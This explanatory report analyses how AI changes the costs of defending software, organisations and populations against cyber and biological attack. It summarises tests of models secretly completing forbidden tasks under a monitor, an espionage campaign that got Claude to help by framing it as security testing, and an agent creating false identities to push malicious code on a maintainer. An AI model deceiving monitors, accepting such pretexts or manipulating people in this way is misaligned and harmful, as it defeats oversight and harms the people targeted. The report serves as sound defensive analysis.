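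Attackers use very few of the flaws that become public. About 95,000 flaws were added to CVE, the main public catalog, from January to mid-November 2026. Hackaday notes that only around 200 of them were on the US government's list of flaws that attackers are known to use. The list misses attacks that nobody has noticed, but it helps users who can't install every fix decide which to install first.

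People still do much of the checking. On 8 October, Anthropic said it had found more than 29,000 possible flaws but had manually reviewed only about 6,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for all findings, and it launched a tool that lets maintainers request a scan and sort the results themselves.

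This shifts the work of checking from Anthropic to the maintainers. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic. Of the 34 he had analyzed by 6 November, 19 were not security flaws and six were real but minor. His rejection rate of 56 percent is far higher than the 9 percent among the reports Anthropic's reviewers had checked by May.

Differences between programs could explain part of this gap. Suppose a scan finds every real flaw in a program but also raises ten false alarms, however many flaws there are. If the program has 100 real flaws, 91 percent of the reports are correct, but if it has ten, only half are. Checking reports therefore costs more per real flaw as a program gets safer, unless the tools also improve.

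### Writing and testing a fix

The systems in DARPA's contest took 45 minutes on average to fix a flaw. Anthropic says the serious flaws that Mythos Preview finds take two weeks on average to fix. As of May, Anthropic had reported an estimated 530 serious flaws to open-source maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Some maintainers had asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly.

Anthropic pointed out that most of these reports were recent. By convention, a software maker has 90 days to fix a flaw before the finder publishes the details. But the number of fixes has grown little since Anthropic said this. Patrick Garrity, a researcher at the security company VulnCheck, has tracked Anthropic's public record of its findings. The table combines his counts from *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers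 with Underwhelming Findings* (2026).

| | Early September 2026 | Early November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 26,153 | 37,966 |
| Listed in the public record | 2,736 | 7,349 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 |

Only 15 more fixes appeared in about two months, even though maintainers already had some 2,100 reports in September. The record probably misses some fixes, because maintainers sometimes fix a flaw without announcing it and Anthropic had not updated the record from May to September. It also appears to exclude flaws that Anthropic's partners found in their own software. Even so, keeping up with the reports would take several times as many fixes as the record shows.

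Companies with paid staff have done better than open-source projects at fixing flaws. In the first three weeks of Claude Security, an Anthropic product that scans a customer's code and suggests fixes, users fixed more than 2,100 flaws. Anthropic attributes the difference to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers.

Volunteers who work on software security are tired. The OpenJS Foundation supports many projects in JavaScript, the main programming language of web pages. Its team that assigns CVE numbers to flaws stopped all security work from 17 September to 6 October and invited other projects to do the same. Gascón (2026) reports in *Newsletter #017* that no emergency arose during the break. The team still published 34 flaws that September, its highest monthly total so far.

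The fixes would cost little compared with other security spending. In May, Anthropic expected its scans of open-source software to find nearly 3,900 serious flaws. If each took one person two weeks of full-time work to fix, the total would be 150 years of work, which would cost $30 million at $200,000 a year. That is about one seven-thousandth of the world's annual spending on information security. The real cost could be lower, because the two weeks may include time spent waiting. But each user of a free program has little reason to pay for a fix that everyone else will get too.

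Most of Project Glasswing's initial funding came as credits for using the model, which were better suited to finding flaws than to paying maintainers. Anthropic later said it would gradually shift its support toward reporting flaws, fixing them, and getting the fixes installed.

### Installing it everywhere

Health care organizations take 491 days on average to patch a flaw, compared with 60 to 90 days in other sectors. Jennifer Roberts, an official at the US health research agency ARPA-H, gave reporters these figures at the DARPA final, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *#DEFCON*. If a fix takes two weeks to write and a hospital then takes 491 days to install it, writing the fix in 45 minutes instead would shorten the total wait by less than 3 percent.

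Installing fixes is also expensive because every user has to do it. If 100,000 organizations each spend two hours testing and installing an update, at $50 an hour, the update costs them $10 million in total, even if finding the flaw cost only $152. Combining fixes saves money. For example, an organization can install Microsoft's 1,100 November fixes as part of one monthly update.

But waiting to release several fixes together has become riskier. The developers of OpenSSH, a widely used program for logging in to other computers, have several times seen AI find a flaw that another researcher then found independently. They have decided to release fixes more often, Hackaday reports, so users will have to install updates more often.

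Some fixes must also pass through several companies. Mythos Preview found a flaw in wolfSSL, security software used in billions of devices, that could have let an attacker convincingly fake a bank's website. wolfSSL's developers have fixed the flaw, but a device with the old version stays vulnerable until its manufacturer issues an update and the owner installs it.

### Do attackers profit from smaller prizes than defenders?

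Researchers can most easily estimate the cost of attack and defense for smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move money on a blockchain. Anyone can see how much money a contract holds and can often read its code. A thief who finds a flaw may be able to take the money at once.

Gervais and Zhou (2025), in *AI Agent Smart Contract Exploit Generation*, built a system that lets a language model search a contract for flaws and test attacks in simulation. They tried six models on 36 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2021 and 2025. Between them, the models succeeded on 26. The 432 runs cost $335 in total.

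Gervais and Zhou then calculated how large a prize must be for a search to pay. They assumed that one contract in 1,000 has a flaw the system can find, that each scan costs $3, and that an attacker and a defender with the same system are equally likely to find it first. Checking 1,000 contracts then costs $3,000. An attacker who wins half the races needs an average prize of $6,000 to break even. The defender receives a bounty of only 10 percent of the prize, so it needs $60,000. In general,

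attacker's break-even prize = 2c/ρ,

defender's break-even prize = 2c/(bρ),

where c is the cost of a scan, ρ (rho) is the fraction of contracts with a flaw, and b is the bounty as a fraction of the prize.

The arithmetic is correct, but the tenfold gap comes entirely from the assumed bounty. With a 20 percent bounty, the defender would need only $30,000. The "defender" here is a bounty hunter who searches other people's contracts. An owner stands to lose the whole prize, so b is 1 and the owner breaks even at $6,000, as the attacker does. If the owner scans the contract before releasing it, there is no race and the break-even point falls to $3,000. An owner about to put $1 million into a contract would spend $3 to prevent an expected loss of $1,000.

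The result is therefore a good argument for larger bounties and for searching before release, but it does not show that AI makes defense ten times as expensive as attack. The dollar amounts are also uncertain. Scans with the best model cost $3.59 on average, which would raise the thresholds to about $7,200 and $72,000. The calculation also leaves out the cost of having people check the results.

Gervais and Zhou also estimated how often their system would find a flaw before a thief used it. In their summary, the success rate is 86 to 89 percent with no delay and 6 to 21 percent when the search starts a week late. These ranges aren't comparable, because only the lower one allows for the chance that the model fails to find the flaw. When both figures allow for that chance, a week's delay cuts the best model's success rate from 47 to 21 percent, a much smaller drop than the one in the summary.

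Later tests have produced different results on how well AI can attack real contracts. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) gave five AI agents up to six hours on each of 22 real incidents, and none produced a profitable attack. In *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), the best agents succeeded in 43.7 percent of attack cases but only 23.4 percent of repair cases. The most successful attacking agent cost $2.39 per case. The tests used different incidents and agents, so they don't show how quickly the technology is improving.

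In Anthropic's simulations, the money that AI models could take from smart contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over a year. Such totals can depend heavily on a few large thefts. In Gervais and Zhou's experiment, a single contract accounted for 92 percent of the money. A scan in Anthropic's study cost $1.22 on average, according to a passage quoted in a reader's comment on Schneier's *AIs Exploiting Smart Contracts* (2025). If one contract in 1,000 has a flaw, that price would lower the break-even prize to about $2,400 for an attacker and $24,000 for a bounty hunter with a 10 percent bounty.

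### Why defenders may gain in the end

A program has a finite number of flaws, so a maker that keeps finding and fixing them should eventually leave attackers with little to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe made this argument precise in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*. In their model, a program has N flaws. The attacker finds A of them and the maker finds D, and neither side's finds affect the other's. The maker fixes everything it finds, so the attacker can expect to have

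A × (N − D)/N

flaws that still work. The table shows what this means for a program with 100 flaws, if each unit of effort finds one flaw. The last column is the cost ratio θ for an attacker who needs one working flaw.

| Flaws the maker finds | Working flaws for an attacker who makes the same effort | Effort an attacker needs for one working flaw | θ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 1.1 | 9 |
| 50 | 25 | 2 | 25 |
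| 90 | 9 | 10 | 9 |
| 99 | 1 | 100 | 1 |

When the attacker and the software maker both search little, they mostly find different flaws, so more searching by both gives the attacker more flaws to use. Once the maker has found over half the flaws, further searching by both leaves the attacker with fewer to use. If AI lowers the cost of searching for everyone, it should therefore help attackers first and defenders later. However, the maker has to find almost every flaw before θ falls to 1, because the attacker needs only one.

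Threatpost's *Zero-Day Market Economics Favor Incentives for Defensive Tools* describes an older estimate that attackers and defenders had found the same flaws 9 percent of the time in new software and 0.8 percent of the time in mature software. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, this overlap equals the fraction of flaws that the maker has found. Both figures would put software of that time near the top of the table, where more searching helps attackers.

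AI may lead attackers and software makers to more of the same flaws, as the OpenSSH developers' experience suggests. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that this would favor defense. Suppose a program has 100 flaws and each side finds 50. If their finds are unrelated, the attacker is left with about 25 flaws that the maker missed. If similar tools lead the maker to 40 of the attacker's 50, the attacker is left with ten. The overlap helps defense only if the maker fixes the shared flaws before the attacker uses them.

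The unfixed reports in Anthropic's record contradict the model's assumption that a flaw is closed once the maker finds it. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025), a paper on organizations that are slow to adopt new defenses, uses the stricter condition that the flaw must be both found and fixed. If the maker and the attacker each find 90 of 100 flaws but the maker fixes only half of those it finds, the attacker has about 50 working flaws instead of nine. Defenders may therefore never reach the bottom of the table through cheaper searching alone.

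### New code and old devices

Garfinkel and Dafoe also assumed that no new flaws appear. Suppose instead that a program gains 20 flaws a year, and its maker finds and fixes 90 percent of all the flaws in it each year. The number left at the end of each year settles at about two. If the maker fixes only half, it settles at 20. If AI helped the maker write three times as much code with the same rate of flaws, and the maker still fixed 90 percent of them, about seven would remain. Defenders can still gain in the long run, as Garfinkel and Dafoe noted, if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

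A software maker can prevent most of this exposure by searching new code for flaws before anyone uses it. Attackers usually can't see a closed program before its release, so the maker can search it first. Anthropic expects models like Mythos Preview to make software much safer in this way. But next year's model may find flaws that this year's model missed, as Mozilla's experience with Firefox shows, so the maker will have to search the same code again.

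If a device never receives updates, cheaper searching for flaws only makes its owner less safe. D in the formula is zero for that owner, however many flaws the maker finds, and attackers can use every flaw they discover. If a maker has sold 10 million cameras and 30 percent never receive updates, 3 million stay exposed.

### When a fix reveals the flaw

Publishing a fix can put people who don't install it at greater risk, because attackers can compare the old and new versions to find the flaw. In November 2026, attackers began using a flaw in some versions of OpenSSH within about a week of the first reports of it. The US government gave its agencies three days to install the fix.

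Under the usual convention, whoever finds a flaw publishes the details about 45 days after a fix becomes available. An organization that takes 491 days to install the fix, the average in health care, would be exposed for almost 15 months after the details are published.

Whether publishing a fix reduces the overall danger depends on how many people install it and how likely attackers were to find the flaw anyway. Suppose attackers have a 10 percent chance of finding a flaw by themselves, and a published fix will certainly reveal it. Every user then has a 10 percent chance of being exposed if the fix isn't published, while publishing it exposes only the users who fail to install it. The fix therefore reduces the average risk only if more than 90 percent of users install it promptly. If AI raises the attackers' chance to 50 percent, that threshold falls to half of users. Keeping a flaw secret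 therefore becomes a worse choice as attackers get better at finding flaws themselves.

### Which costs will last

Some of the present cost comes from searching decades of old code for the first time with tools this capable. Suppose a software maker with $10 million a year to spend has 1,000 old flaws and adds 50 new ones a year, and each costs $5,000 to find and fix. Clearing the old flaws over two years takes 25 percent of its budget each year, and fixing the new ones takes another 2.5 percent, so the maker must spend 27.5 percent for two years and 2.5 percent afterwards. Spreading the work on the old flaws over ten years lowers the total to 7.5 percent a year during that time but leaves users exposed for longer.

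| Step | Mostly temporary | Recurring |
|---|---|---|
| Finding flaws | First search of old code | Searching new code, and searching everything again with better models |
| Checking reports | Reviewing reports already waiting | Rejecting false alarms |
| Writing and testing fixes | Fixing flaws in old code | Fixing flaws in new code |
| Installing fixes | Replacing devices that can't receive updates | Testing and installing each new release |

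The temporary costs could return each time a better model finds flaws that earlier ones missed. They should shrink if each new model finds fewer flaws in old code than the one before, but the number rose between Firefox 148 and 150. The November totals don't show a clear decline either. Microsoft fixed fewer flaws in November than in October, when it fixed more than 1,400, but one month's fall is weak evidence of how many are left.

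Of the recurring costs, installing updates is the least likely to fall when flaws become cheaper to find. A hospital that needs two hours of staff time for each update spends 24 hours a year if updates are monthly and 104 hours if they are weekly. Automatic updates could save much of that staff time, but they would not reduce the downtime.

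## AI and the cost of defending working organisations against intrusion and fraud

A hospital that installs every software update can still lose its patient records if a nurse types her password into a fake login page. So organizations also pay to watch their networks, check who is logging in, train staff, remove intruders and restore damaged systems. Some of these costs are fixed, while others rise with each attempted attack.

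Suppose a company spends $600,000 a year on monitoring tools, login checks and training, an amount that depends mainly on how many machines and employees it has. It also faces 1,000 attempted attacks a year. Examining each attempt costs $100 in staff time, and the 1 percent that get in cost $20,000 each to clean up.

| Yearly cost | Now | Ten times as many attempts | Ten times as many attempts, with better defenses |
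|---|---|---|---|
| Tools, login checks and training | $600,000 | $600,000 | $600,000 |
| Examining attempts | $100,000 | $1,000,000 | $100,000 |
| Removing intruders and recovering | $200,000 | $2,000,000 | $200,000 |
| Total | $900,000 | $3,600,000 | $900,000 |

In the last column, automation has cut the cost of examining an attempt to $10, and only 0.1 percent of attempts get in. The company needs both improvements. If only the cost of examination fell, it would still pay $2.7 million, because most of the extra cost comes from intruders who succeed.

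### How far AI gets in an undefended network

In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed a 32-step attack on "The Last Ones", a simulated company network that Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) built to measure how well AI can carry out a whole attack. The attacker starts with access to one part of the network and tries to take over all of it. AISI estimates in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* that the attack would take people about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 steps across its attempts, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

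Later models finished the attack more often. The table combines AISI's April results with those in its *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published in May. It also includes a July result from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 5, as quoted in onyxdigital's *It was in the system card*.

| Model | Reported in 2026 | Attempts that completed all 32 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 of 10 |
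| OpenAI's GPT-5.5 | May | 3 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 of 10 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 8 of 10 |

The gap between 6 and 8 successes could easily be luck, since each model had only ten attempts. In an earlier test, GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. The newer version of Mythos Preview was also the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts.

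AISI gave each attempt a budget of 100 million tokens, the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. Anthropic's list price for Mythos Preview was $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, and an AI agent reads far more than it writes. An attempt that used the whole budget would cost roughly $2,500, or less with discounts for rereading the same text, and at most $12,500. At a success rate of six in ten, each completed attack would cost about $4,200. Twenty hours of a human expert's work at $150 an hour would cost $3,000.

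At those prices, AI mainly saved attackers from having to find an expert, though it may save them money later. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a Center for a New American Security report unrelated to Lindsay's article of the same title, notes that the price of a given level of AI capability has fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020. Another year at that rate would reduce the cost of the completed attack to about $420.

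AISI also measures how quickly AI is becoming able to complete longer hacking tasks. It gives models self-contained problems and estimates the longest ones they can solve 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a human expert would need. Its estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 16 minutes. In November 2025, AISI estimated that the task length models could handle was doubling every eight months, or growing nearly threefold a year. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months, which is nearly sixfold growth a year.

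Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted, but AISI could not tell whether a faster trend had begun. Only six of its problems take an expert eight hours or more, the longest takes 12, and both models solved nearly all six. The estimate of 4.7 months is fairly stable, since it stays between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any one earlier model is left out. Longer problems might still be harder for AI than their length suggests.

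Attackers can use open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, instead of the newest models from American companies. In July, AISI reported that two leading open-weight models performed about as well on hacking tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. A company that hosts its own model can block harmful requests and close accounts, but nobody can do that for a model running on an attacker's own machines.

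### What happens when someone is watching

AISI's ranges are easier to attack than a well-run company. They have no staff looking for intruders, no software to stop them, and no penalty for a model that sets off alarms. AISI concluded only that these models can attack small, weakly secured networks once they have access. In April it said it planned to build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response, but its list of posts up to late October includes no results from them.

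Even modest monitoring could make a 32-step attack much less likely to succeed. Suppose a model completes the attack 80 percent of the time when nobody is watching, and each step has a 5 percent chance of alerting someone who stops it. The success rate then falls to about 15 percent. At $2,500 an attempt, the cost of each completed attack rises from about $3,100 to $16,000. At that cost, many small companies would no longer be worth attacking. If each step had only a 1 percent chance of alerting someone, the success rate would still be 58 percent.

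In *Closing the Sim-to-Real Gap*, Prinos and Brush (2026) ran an automated attacker called NodeZero against eight machines protected by Microsoft Defender, a commercial product that watches each computer for suspicious behavior and can respond without waiting for a person. In early trials, Defender locked user accounts, cut machines off from the network and stopped NodeZero from stealing passwords, so several attacks in a row achieved almost nothing.

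Those attacks were not a fair test of a first intrusion, because alerts left over from previous runs had already led Defender to treat the machines as high-risk. Prinos and Brush began clearing the alerts between runs to finish their experiment. They also work for the company that sells NodeZero, which was not one of the models AISI tested.

AI models are less reliable at avoiding detection than at breaking in. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for hacking ability, reported in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* (September 2026) that OpenAI's newest model succeeded in all of its simulated network attacks, up from 94 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. On tasks that required evading detection, the two models scored 52 and 51 percent. GPT-6 Astra also failed to break into fully hardened targets.

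Anthropic's tests give a different picture of progress in stealth. They measure how often a model can secretly carry out a forbidden task while another model monitors it. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5.1 succeeded 22 percent of the time without step-by-step reasoning and 13.9 percent of the time with it. Mythos Preview had succeeded 15 percent of the time against an older, weaker monitor. Stealth had improved, but the stronger monitor used to test Mythos 5.1 offset much of the gain. These tests concern a company monitoring its own AI agents, so they are only indirect evidence about outside intruders.

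### What attackers have done with AI

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about 30 organizations, including technology companies, banks, chemical makers and government agencies. The group broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work, with people making four to six important decisions in each campaign. The operators got Claude to do this by presenting it as legitimate security testing.

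If people had to do only 10 to 20 percent of the work, the same team could run five to ten times as many campaigns. The real gain was probably smaller, because the model's output sometimes included passwords that didn't work or "secrets" that were already public, so the operators had to check it. Anthropic was the main source for this account, and it published few technical details that other investigators could use to verify it.

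Other reports describe AI making familiar attacks faster and easier. *AI Security Report 2026*, from the security company Sophos, describes a group that used AI agents to test ways around detection software faster than a human developer could. Sophos found little evidence of entirely new kinds of attack. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* reports that one model used a break-in that a different model had already achieved, which saved time and money. An organization that only partly cleans up after an intrusion may therefore make the next one cheaper for the attacker.

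Large hacking operations still seem to need people. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.1, it placed the model in the lower of its two categories of hacking risk, which covers models that depend on human input to complete large-scale operations. It added that the model was getting closer to the higher category, which covers models that can run such operations alone.

### Fraud and impersonation

According to Withers, experts generally agreed as of 2025 that AI had helped attackers most with deceiving people. Spelling mistakes used to give away many fraudulent emails, but AI has removed those mistakes.

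Experiments suggest that AI matches skilled fraudsters and costs much less. In *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), Fred Heiding and colleagues sent fake emails to 101 study participants. Of those who received generic messages, 12 percent clicked on the link, compared with 54 percent of those who received messages that AI had researched and written for each person. Messages by human experts also had a 54 percent click rate. If an expert earning $60 an hour needs half an hour per email, 1,000 emails cost $30,000. At ten cents each, AI could produce them for $100.

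A click is only the first step in a fraud, and data on completed frauds are much weaker than data on clicks. In IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*, which studied 600 organizations, attackers had used AI in 16 percent of breaches, mostly to write deceptive messages or impersonate people. Victims often can't tell whether a person or a machine wrote an email, so the true figure could be much higher or lower. The figure also doesn't show how many of those breaches would have happened without AI.

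Successful impersonation can be very expensive. In early 2024, an employee of the engineering company Arup in Hong Kong transferred about $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to imitate the company's chief financial officer and other colleagues. AI agents can also create false identities. During an AISI test in July 2026, an agent created several and tried to persuade a real software maintainer to accept malicious code, according to onyxdigital.

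Some defenses work however convincing the imitation is. A company can require staff to confirm large payments by calling a number it already has on file. If a company makes 20,000 payments a year and each call takes five minutes, confirming all of them takes about 1,700 hours, or $83,000 at $50 an hour. Confirming only the largest 1,000 costs about $4,200. Neither figure rises when fraudsters make more attempts. Security keys, small login devices that do not work on fake websites, have the same advantage. By contrast, training staff to spot suspicious messages becomes less useful as the messages improve.

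### Alarms, false alarms and staff hours

Organizations already receive far more alerts than their staff can read. Prinos and Brush cite a four-year study of security teams that received between 24,000 and 134,000 alerts a day. Only 0.01 percent of these, or between two and thirteen a day, came from real attacks. They also cite a finding that analysts spend more than a quarter of their time on false alarms.

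Examining 24,000 alerts a day at ten minutes each would take 4,000 hours, so no team examines them all with care. If an AI system could dismiss 99 percent of the false alarms while keeping 90 percent of the real alerts, about 242 alerts a day would remain. These would take 40 hours to examine, or full shifts for five analysts, and more than 99 percent of them would still be false. The system would also have dismissed one real alert in ten, though an attack that sets off several alerts would probably still be noticed.

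Existing tools also miss many attacks. Prinos and Brush cite a study in which three sets of detection rules covered only about half of the attack techniques in a standard catalog. They also cite a study in which researchers ran four realistic attacks against eleven commercial products, and most of the products neither blocked nor recorded most of the attacks.

AI has done poorly at searching for intruders without help. Simbian, a company that sells automation to security teams, gave AI agents raw activity records from Windows computers and asked them to find the exact times of malicious events. *Cyber Defense Benchmark* (Chona, Kozlov and Kumar, 2026) describes the test, and Black Hat MEA's *Why AI isn't ready to replace cybersecurity jobs* reports the results for 11 models in more than 880 runs. To pass, a model had to find more than half of the malicious events for every type of attacker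 tactic, and none did. A model could fail because of one type of tactic, so failing doesn't mean that it found less than half of the events overall. Simbian benefits if customers believe that a model alone is not enough.

AI seems more useful as an assistant to trained staff. According to Withers, Microsoft reported that its Security Copilot made security workers faster and more accurate. IBM found that organizations that used AI and automation extensively in security contained breaches 80 days sooner, and their breaches cost $1.9 million less on average. Those organizations may also have had more money and better staff, so AI may explain only part of the difference.

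Software that acts alone saves the most time, but it has to make far fewer mistakes. If the system in the example cut off a computer after each of its 242 remaining alerts, it would wrongly interrupt about 240 people a day. If each person lost an hour, that would be 240 hours of lost work to save analysts 40 hours. Microsoft therefore advises customers to monitor a new blocking rule for 30 days before switching it on. In Prinos and Brush's lab, someone also had to manually unlock each user account that Defender had locked.

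### Withers on why AI may come to favor attackers

Withers thought that AI had helped defenders on balance up to 2025, because it let them watch large networks and respond quickly. He gave three reasons why that might change, but stressed that the outcome was not settled.

His first reason is the cost of running the best models, known as inference cost. Ordinary security software costs almost nothing to run on one more machine, but a powerful AI model costs money each time it runs. If a thorough search for weaknesses costs $2,500 per system, a company with 1,000 systems must pay $2.5 million to search them all. An attacker who needs only one way in can search ten of them for $25,000.

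AISI's results support part of this argument. On its ranges, models kept making progress as they used more tokens, up to the limit of 100 million, so an attacker who spends more on one target can expect to get further. But defenders may not need to match that spending everywhere. The UK Government's *When AI Leaves the Lab* reports that nine government organizations paid £13,000 to search their public code for flaws, which produced 407 findings, and that many models did about equally well with a good setup. The harder problem was finding enough people to check the results. So far, inference costs look like a smaller burden on defenders than staff time.

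Withers's second reason is that AI may automate attacks from start to finish. Sophisticated attacks have taken months of preparation, which he thinks helps explain why hacking played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. An AI system that could prepare an attack in days would be far more useful to an army. Such a system could also work inside a sealed network without communicating with its operators, and that communication often gives intruders away.

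This argument has gained the most support since he wrote. In September 2025 AI had only early abilities of this kind, but within ten months a model was completing a 20-hour attack in most of its attempts. The results on evasion and hardened targets suggest that this success would not carry over to well-defended networks, and the espionage campaign still needed people at important points.

His third reason is that mistakes harm defenders more than attackers. A criminal whose AI fails at one company can try another, while a hospital whose AI shuts down the wrong machine may harm patients. The false-alarm figures fit this argument well. Unreliable AI also wastes attackers' time, as the false claims in the espionage campaign did, but attackers can usually tolerate more failures.

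### Lohn on why there is no single answer

Lohn described 18 asymmetries between attack and defense, nine in favor of each, but did not try to decide which side has the advantage. He called his assessments of AI's effect on these asymmetries preliminary. He also considered several levels of AI ability, since a tool that needs supervision may affect an asymmetry differently from one that works reliably alone. The table compares five of his asymmetries with later evidence.

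| Asymmetry | Favors | Evidence since |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders can observe their networks | Defense | Defender stopped several attacks in Prinos and Brush's lab, but no model passed Simbian's test |
| Attack takes time | Defense | Models can do 20 hours of expert work without help |
| There are more defenders than attackers | Defense | A few operators used AI against about 30 organizations |
| Attackers choose whom to strike | Offense | Models succeed against weak networks but fail against hardened ones |
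| Defense requires reliability | Offense | Most alerts are false, so automatic responses can interrupt a lot of work |

AI appears to be weakening two of the defenders' advantages, time and numbers. The evidence is mixed on how it affects a third, observation. Observation matters most because a defender who notices an intruder early can stop a long attack before it does much damage. A reliable AI monitor could offset much of what attackers have gained, but no test so far has shown that one exists.

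The evidence is clearest for organizations that don't monitor their networks. AI can already take over small, weakly secured networks once it has access, and the cost of doing so is likely to fall. Many of these organizations will need to start monitoring. Some analysts quoted by SecurityBrief recommend managed services, which spread the cost of a monitoring team over many customers. A small company that had spent almost nothing on monitoring would still see security take up a larger share of its spending if it bought such a service.

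## AI and the cost of defense against biological attack

A contagious disease spreads without further effort from whoever released it, whereas a computer intruder usually has to work to reach each new victim. If infections double every three days, one case becomes about a billion in 90 days. Defenders have to make every vaccine, mask and test and deliver them to whole populations.

In 2025, Casey Aveggio and colleagues at RAND, a research organization, concluded that biology currently favors the attacker. Turner's *Asymmetries in Biosecurity* (2025) summarizes their reasons, which include speed and cost. Making a dangerous pathogen might cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, while vaccines, stockpiles and staff cost billions and require continual spending. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known human pathogens and countless possible variants, so they can pick one that defenders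 are least prepared for. They can also try again after a failure, while a single failure of defense could be catastrophic. However, defenders have more money and better laboratories, and they don't need to work in secret.

The gap between the cost of a biological attack and the cost of defending against it is smaller than it looks, because most attempts fail. Suppose an attempt costs $500,000 and a defense costs $1 billion, or 2,000 times as much. If only one attempt in 1,000 would succeed without the defense, attackers must spend an average of $500 million for each success, and the defense costs only twice that. The same defense may also work against many attackers for years.

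### What holds attackers back

Making biological weapons takes practical skill that is hard to learn from written instructions, as well as materials and equipment that may attract attention. Results are unreliable even for well-funded groups. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, whose members included trained scientists, tried to use biological weapons in the early 1990s but caused no known deaths with them.

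A contagious disease can spread back to the attacker's own people. That risk gives most states a strong reason not to use one, and a criminal who wants money has little to gain from a pandemic. The risk doesn't deter a group that wants to kill indiscriminately. Much of the danger therefore depends on how hard it is for such a group to acquire the skill to carry out an attack.

### What the main defenses cost

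Patel, Milton and colleagues (2025), in *Physical Approaches to Civilian Biodefense*, asked how the United States could keep essential services running during a severe airborne outbreak, before any vaccine was ready. Their answer for a fast-spreading disease combines reusable respirators with cleaner indoor air. The full study, which RAND (2025) published, sets this requirement for the most exposed workers:

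inward protection × outward protection × air changes per hour ≥ 100,000.

A respirator with an inward protection factor of 200 lets in one particle in 200. Outward protection works the same way for the air an infected person breathes out. One air change per hour removes or kills about 63 percent of the airborne pathogens in a room within an hour. If everyone wears a respirator with a factor of 200 in both directions, 2.5 air changes per hour are enough, because 200 × 200 × 2.5 = 100,000. If the respirators filter only inhaled air, the room needs 500 air changes per hour.

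RAND estimated that 16 million workers would need protection. Giving each worker a $50 respirator would cost $800 million. Cleaning the air in their workplaces would take about 10 million portable filters, which would cost $1 billion at $100 each. These prices allow for a rushed order but leave out storage and replacement.

The estimate also assumes that nearly everyone wears a respirator properly. If poor fit cut the protection factor to 50 in each direction, the rooms would need 40 air changes per hour. That would take 160 million portable filters and cost $16 billion, so some training in respirator use could save more than it costs.

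Other estimates differ on the price and the number of workers. *The four pillars*, an essay that proposes defenses against engineered pathogens, suggests stockpiling 30 million respirators for less than $500 million, or less than $17 each, a third of RAND's price. The Federation of American Scientists' *Protecting U.S. Critical Infrastructure with Resilience Caches of Reusable Respirators* counts about 50 million essential workers and puts the cost at around $3 per worker, or $150 million, a year. A $30 respirator that lasts ten years costs $3 a year without replacement filters, so the true figure is probably somewhat higher.

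Reusable respirators are far cheaper than disposable masks in a long outbreak. Giving 50 million workers one disposable mask a day for 180 days would take 9 billion masks and cost about $9 billion at $1 each. Reusable respirators for the same workers would cost $1.5 billion at $30 each. In 2022, the American national stockpile held about 540 million disposable masks, enough to supply these workers for less than 11 days.

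To detect a new disease early, laboratories can read all the genetic material in a sample, a method called metagenomic sequencing, instead of testing for one known pathogen at a time. Patel and colleagues recommend sequencing wastewater from ten major international airports and nasal swabs from 10,000 volunteers every day. IFP, an American policy institute, proposes spending up to $100 million a year for two or three years to build a national system.

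*The four pillars* sets the goal of noticing any new pathogen by the time it has infected 0.1 percent of people. If infections double every three days, half the population would be infected about 27 days later. Detection at 1 percent would leave only 17 days.

Companies that make DNA to order can check each request against lists of dangerous sequences. The cost of this screening is less clear, but if it added 5 percent to the price of $5 billion in orders a year worldwide, it would come to $250 million. Rapid vaccines are also hard to price because they require factories that stand idle until an outbreak. The table is based on the assumptions that these factories cost $1 billion a year, respirators and filters need replacing every five years, and American output is $30 trillion.

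| Defense | Standing cost per year | Share of output |
|---|---|---|
| DNA screening, worldwide (assumed) | $250 million | 0.0002% of world output |
| Early detection, US | $100 million | 0.0003% |
| Respirators for 16 million US workers | $160 million | 0.0005% |
| Air filters for their workplaces | $200 million | 0.0007% |
| Vaccine factories kept ready, US (assumed) | $1 billion | 0.003% |

Even if the United States paid for everything in the table, it would spend about $1.7 billion a year, or $5 per person. That is 0.006 percent of American output, roughly one five-hundredth of the share that goes to the armed forces. Even ten times that amount would be a small part of what the country spends on security.

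### Standing costs and outbreak costs

A stockpile costs money every year, whether or not anyone attacks. Other costs arise only in an outbreak. If each of 340 million Americans needed two doses of a vaccine at $20 a dose, they would cost $13.6 billion, or about 0.05 percent of annual US output. Delivering the doses and running the air filters would add to that cost.

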